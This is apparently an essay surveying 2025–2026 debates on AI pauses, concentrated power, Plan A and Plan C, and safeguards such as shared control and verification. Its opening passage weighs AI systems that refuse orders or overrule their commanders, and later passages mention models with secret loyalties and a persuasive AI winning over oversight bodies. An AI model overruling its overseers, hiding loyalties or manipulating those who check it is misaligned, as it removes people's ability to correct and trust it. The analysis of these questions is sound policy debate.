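Training models to refuse orders creates a difficulty for people who fear misalignment. An AI system that obeys every order would be ideal for carrying out a coup, but one that overrules its commanders whenever it judges them illegitimate is close to being out of control. The example of the KGB troops suggests a way to reduce this conflict, since they stopped the coup by declining to act and didn't have to seize the Kremlin themselves. A model that could refuse orders, but would never resist its commanders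 in other ways, would still deny a plotter its labour. It would sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, which could be harmful in a war.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose power without any coup. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and political ideas need people to pass them on. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Losing influence in one area then weakens people's influence in the others. For example, a company can spend money it earns through AI on lobbying, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to resist them.

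Governments that get most of their income from oil offer a rough comparison, because they depend less on their taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its institutions kept control of the money. This suggests that countries should decide how to share the income from AI, and how to protect voters' power, while their governments still need their citizens' work.

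Gradual disempowerment complicates the case for decentralisation. Having thousands of rival AI companies would make a coup harder but do little to stop people losing power gradually, because each company would still have to replace people with machines or lose customers to a company that did. Slowing this process would probably take a rule that applied to all the competitors at once, which again requires somebody to enforce it.

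### Forcing technology to spread

Buterin's essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025) looks for ways to limit powerful institutions without creating a stronger one above them. He says people rightly fear big government, big business and what he calls the big mob, but want the progress that large organisations can bring. Two things used to restrain such organisations. Growth made them slow and hard to coordinate, and their knowledge leaked to competitors as staff changed jobs and rivals copied their products. Buterin thinks automation is weakening the first restraint. The second is weakening because a company can now let people use a product over the internet while giving them no way to study or alter it.

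His remedy is to force technology to spread. He points to the European Union's rule that phones must use the same charging socket, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax modelled on Europe's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions behind their goods. The tax would be higher for companies with more proprietary technology, and zero for those that shared their technology openly. He supports tools that work with a company's product without its permission, such as an independent app for reading a social network.

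California courts have long refused to enforce most noncompete agreements, and AI researchers there have moved from Google to OpenAI and from OpenAI to Anthropic, taking what they knew with them. No company has kept a long lead. This freedom to change employers has spread power among companies, but it has also made them somewhat less cautious by helping to create the race that Amodei now wants to slow.

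Forced sharing is safest for technologies that few people could use to do great harm, such as a common charging socket. A tax that pushed companies to publish models capable of helping with a biological weapon would be much harder to defend, and Buterin relies on defensive technology to make a world of many powerful groups survivable. A government could still apply the idea selectively, for instance by requiring companies to let customers move their data to a rival's model, or to publish their safety-testing methods.

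Naam (2026), a computer scientist and investor, goes further in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* and calls concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He wants many organisations and people to have powerful AI. He argues that the most advanced AI is not a natural monopoly, a business in which one supplier always ends up cheapest, and that people defending power grids and other vital systems need broad access to it. So far, the leading companies are close to one another, which supports his argument. That support would disappear if one company's AI became good enough at AI research to turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

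### Plan A and its control over chips

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI without handing it to one group is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's training delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

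The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* treats concentrated power as a danger nearly as serious as extinction. Even if a company succeeded in aligning its AI, a tiny group or a single person could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies know this and carry on because each thinks he is the lesser evil.

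Under Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that makes all AI research public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, then develop more capable systems slowly and in the open. The countries also enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, but the targets are data centres instead of cities, so a country that raced ahead would risk losing its own computing power.

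This would spread power between countries and companies more evenly than a race would, but it would do less for people who live under a bad government. If Washington and Beijing each kept to the deal and used their permitted AI to watch their own citizens, neither would have any reason to threaten the other's data centres. Public research gives citizens some protection, because outsiders could examine the methods behind the models and would be more likely to notice a secret loyalty.

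The delay also depends on controlling chips, and this is the part of Plan A closest to what Andreessen fears, a world government watching every computer. Whether the controls would be dystopian depends mostly on which chips they covered. Inspecting a few thousand large data centres, each using as much electricity as a town, would intrude on hardly anyone's private life, and those are the only places where anyone can train the most capable models today.

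By 2040, enforcing a pause on dangerous AI models could mean searching homes. Suppose such a model takes 100,000 chips to train in 2026, and better methods halve that number every year. By 2040, about six chips would be enough (100,000 ÷ 2¹⁴). Publishing all research would make enforcement harder still, because anyone who cheated could start from the best methods available. After a three-year pause, the number would still be 12,500, which inspectors could plausibly find. The longer a pause lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement has to become, unless the agreement also slows research into training models with fewer chips or safety researchers first work out how to make the models safe.

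### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Governments may never agree to anything like Plan A, and people who want a pause disagree about what careful companies should do in the meantime. In *Against SURA* (31 October 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a worldwide pause, which he hopes would last for decades. He uses "Plan A" for any such pause, not only the AI Futures Project's version. He also wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C, in case the race continues.

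Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead as they can. When superintelligence is very close, they agree among themselves to pause and use their lead for alignment research, helped by AI systems just short of superintelligence. A six-month lead over the nearest careless company would give them six months of research. They would then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned, just before the careless company could release its own. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if a global pause does not come in time.

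Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects its competitors to continue. Its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI whatever its rivals do. Alexander objects that people who follow this advice give up the lead that Plan C depends on and add little or nothing to the chance of a global pause.

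Some invented numbers show what the dispute turns on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, and an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it happens. Let s be the chance of a good outcome under Plan C. The overall chance is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × s

If SURA raised the chance of a pause to 12 per cent but cut s by a quarter, it would improve the overall odds only if s started below about 7 per cent. If it raised the chance of a pause to 20 per cent with the same cut to s, it would improve the odds for any starting s below about 27 per cent. SURA therefore has a good case among people who think a superintelligence built in a hurry would almost certainly kill everyone, and among those who expect resignations and one-sided pauses to change many minds in government.

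Mowshowitz expects more from such gestures than Alexander does. He thinks quitting a leading lab and sounding the alarm obviously works, and that many of the actions Alexander criticises help Plan C as well as the campaign for a pause. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback, and says it isn't obvious whether a little more of it would help or hurt. The two disagree less than the tone of their essays suggests, since both want a global pause and want somebody to prepare for not getting one.

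Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends Alexander's side with an economic argument that explicitly links safety to concentrated power. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their systems more closely during training, or by waiting when something looks wrong. Both cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some power over its market. If the leading companies stopped, those behind them would catch up and take bigger risks. Mechanize sponsored the post, but Decker says this does not affect his views. His argument makes sense for ordinary safety spending, but a company that can afford caution may not choose it, and market power also gives the company's leaders more of what they would need for a coup.

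Anthropic, which also opposes stopping alone, called in June for AI developers to set up a way to pause in case systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

### A pause that a company can call off

A company can pause on its own without giving up the race for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and that Alexander admits this deep in his essay. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models. Its researchers keep their jobs and move to alignment or to products based on existing models. If no other company follows, it resumes training.

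Such a pause is easier to arrange than a joint one because the company can define it to suit its own teams and projects, and agree on common terms with others later. It also limits how much of its lead the company can lose. If a company with a six-month lead paused for two months and no rival joined it, it would still be about four months ahead. Under SURA as Alexander defines it, the company would keep falling behind for as long as its rivals continued.

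Alexander's alternative is to ask companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving argues that this isn't necessarily easier than getting one company to pause. To keep such a promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really stopped, or would stop if it did, and companies seldom act on evidence like that. Irving's own plan has some of the same trouble at the end of the pause, when executives have to decide whether a competitor's half-measures count as following. Investors would also press them to decide that the half-measures don't count.

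The conditional pause is the most promising option a company can take on its own, because it tests whether others will also hold back, and the company can decide in advance how much to give up. The company does not need to become dominant first, and it can still turn to Plan C if the pause fails.

### Whether Plan C is a bid for power

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He compares it with the open nationalism of technologists who simply want America to win. He finds Alexander's version wiser and better intentioned, but thinks the two are the same in practice, because in both the good side races to build a dangerous technology so that it has time to do good before the bad side catches up.

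Buterin uses Alexander's own earlier writing to argue against him. In a 2010s essay, Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence works equally well for anyone, so if people use only weapons like it, the good side wins only by luck. Buterin argues that a race to superintelligence is also such a weapon, since it rewards whoever is fastest and every competitor can believe that it is the responsible one. He follows a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. If every group that trusted itself pursued Plan C, the result would be secret races.

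Buterin thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from seeking terms that most of the world could accept (a "large-coalition" outlook) to relying on a few trusted insiders (a "small-coalition" one). This explains his sympathy for Chinese developers of open models, whose customers do not have to depend on a group in another country. EconoTimes reports a more practical worry, that Plan C would breed mistrust among the safety-minded labs. Each would have to believe that the others had paused, just when cheating would bring the greatest advantage.

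His summary is a little unfair to Alexander, who presents Plan C as what to do if the world refuses something better. But it identifies a real gap. In the plan, a few companies release an "aligned" superintelligence, but "aligned" could mean aligned with very different things. A system that faithfully served the head of one company would count as a technical success. Defenders of Plan C therefore have to say who would decide the system's aims and how outsiders could check for a secret loyalty before the release.

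*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer on X. He repeated that his first choice was for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and that his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that bargaining might fail, but he had never thought that the better side should surrender when it does. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

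In one of Pace's own analogies, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a citizens' militia decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would hardly reward the militia. In another, a company that works on AI safety begins building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

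Both men have chosen cases that suit them. Ukraine's army does not threaten to kill everyone in Ukraine if it wins, whereas a company that wins the race to superintelligence might kill everyone, including its own staff, and this difference favours Pace. But the Mexican government in his analogy can arrest both groups, while the main reason for Plan C is that no authority has yet stopped all the companies. His analogy is a good guide for a government that can act, but Alexander's comparisons, though imperfect, are closer to the position of an employee at a careful company when governments won't act.

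The AI Futures Project agrees that it is generally right to choose the lesser evil, but it will not campaign for a plan with such a high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship. It would rather promote something good and hope that enough others do the same. A person can take that position in public and still prepare a fallback, roughly as Lifland does with his plan to resume development slowly if talks with China fail.

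The plans differ in who would end up in charge and in how that could go wrong.

| Plan | Who would control the most capable AI | How that power could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Dozens of companies, under rules that governments enforce on one another | The governments keep the deal and oppress their own citizens |
| Plan C (Alexander's fallback) | One or a few companies that take alignment seriously | They keep the power, or wrongly believe their system is aligned |
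| SURA | Companies that refuse to stop, unless governments step in | The least careful developers take the lead |
| Conditional pause (Irving) | The same companies as now, with a delay if others follow | Competitors use the pause to catch up |
| Plural AI (Naam) | Many companies, institutions and individuals | A small group causes a disaster, or one developer pulls far ahead |

### What Washington did with its power in 2026

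Several of these plans would begin with the American government. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest it may be good to start with rules for American companies and turn them into an international agreement later. They argue that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Such rules would also give one administration a great deal of control over the world's leading AI companies, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how an administration might use it.

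In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the country now has licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

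These events support both fears in this debate. They show that a government can halt a leading company's models within days, so people who call a pause unenforceable are at least partly wrong. But officials did it with a law that Congress wrote to control trade, and customers lost the models for nearly three weeks. A company that knows the government can do this has a reason to stay on good terms with it, regardless of the published rules. Early access is also dangerous because, for up to 30 days, officials may have a more capable model than anyone outside the company that made it, which is a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

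Accelerationists usually conclude that governments should have no licensing power over AI. The June case suggests a different conclusion, because the government used such a power without formally having it. A licensing law could state which abilities a model must not have, set a deadline for decisions, and let companies appeal to a court. Officials would then have less freedom to punish critics than under an informal system with secret terms. The law would still raise costs for small developers, and a future Congress could widen it.

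### What safeguards would cost

Shared control is the most direct protection against abuse. Suppose a body that can shut down dangerous AI has a 2 per cent chance each year of abusing that power, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing to act when a real danger appears. The table compares giving the power to one such body with dividing it among three that decide independently.

| Who must agree before anyone can act | Yearly chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act in a real emergency |
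|---|---|---|
| One body | 2% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 27% |

Requiring any two of three bodies to agree reduces both abuse and missed emergencies compared with trusting one body. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates abuse but would miss many emergencies. Under Buterin's 2025 scheme for cutting the world's computing power, by contrast, any one of three bodies could stop the machines by withholding its signature. The benefits of requiring agreement disappear if the bodies are not really independent. Three agencies whose heads answer to the same president may act as one, and a persuasive AI system might win over all three with the same argument.

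The same idea can apply to a model itself. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Buterin favours splitting a model's weights among several parties so that none could run it alone. It adds that he wants cryptographic checks and international oversight, so that safety does not depend on one laboratory with a decisive lead. Splitting the weights would answer part of his objection to Plan C, since a careful company could share control of its superintelligence before finishing it. But it would probably make a model slower and more expensive to run, and the holders would have to agree on what to use it for.

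Verification lets each side keep a promise without having to trust the other, but the tools for it are not ready. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from lab employees, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them, though one signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating could also see trade secrets, and a spy among them could pass a company's methods to a rival. Hardware that proved what kind of work a chip was doing and revealed nothing else would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to check that no government had built in a way to bypass it.

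An expiry date can keep an emergency measure from outliving the emergency, but only if legislators are willing to let the measure lapse. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records under a provision due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it, and apart from a brief lapse in 2015, it stayed in force until 2020. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A short expiry date also reduces safety, because companies could stockpile chips and wait. Expiry dates would protect people better if renewal required fresh evidence of danger from people outside the agency that held the power.

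A narrow rule limits what officials can do even when the other safeguards fail. If it covered only the few sites able to train the most capable models, officials would have no reason to read anyone's messages. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly concentrate on plants that handle particular chemicals. But a narrow rule would do nothing about a dangerous model that people had already downloaded, and as training methods improved, more of the danger would move outside the inspected data centres. Legislators would then have to choose between widening the rule and accepting a risk they had once thought serious enough to forbid.
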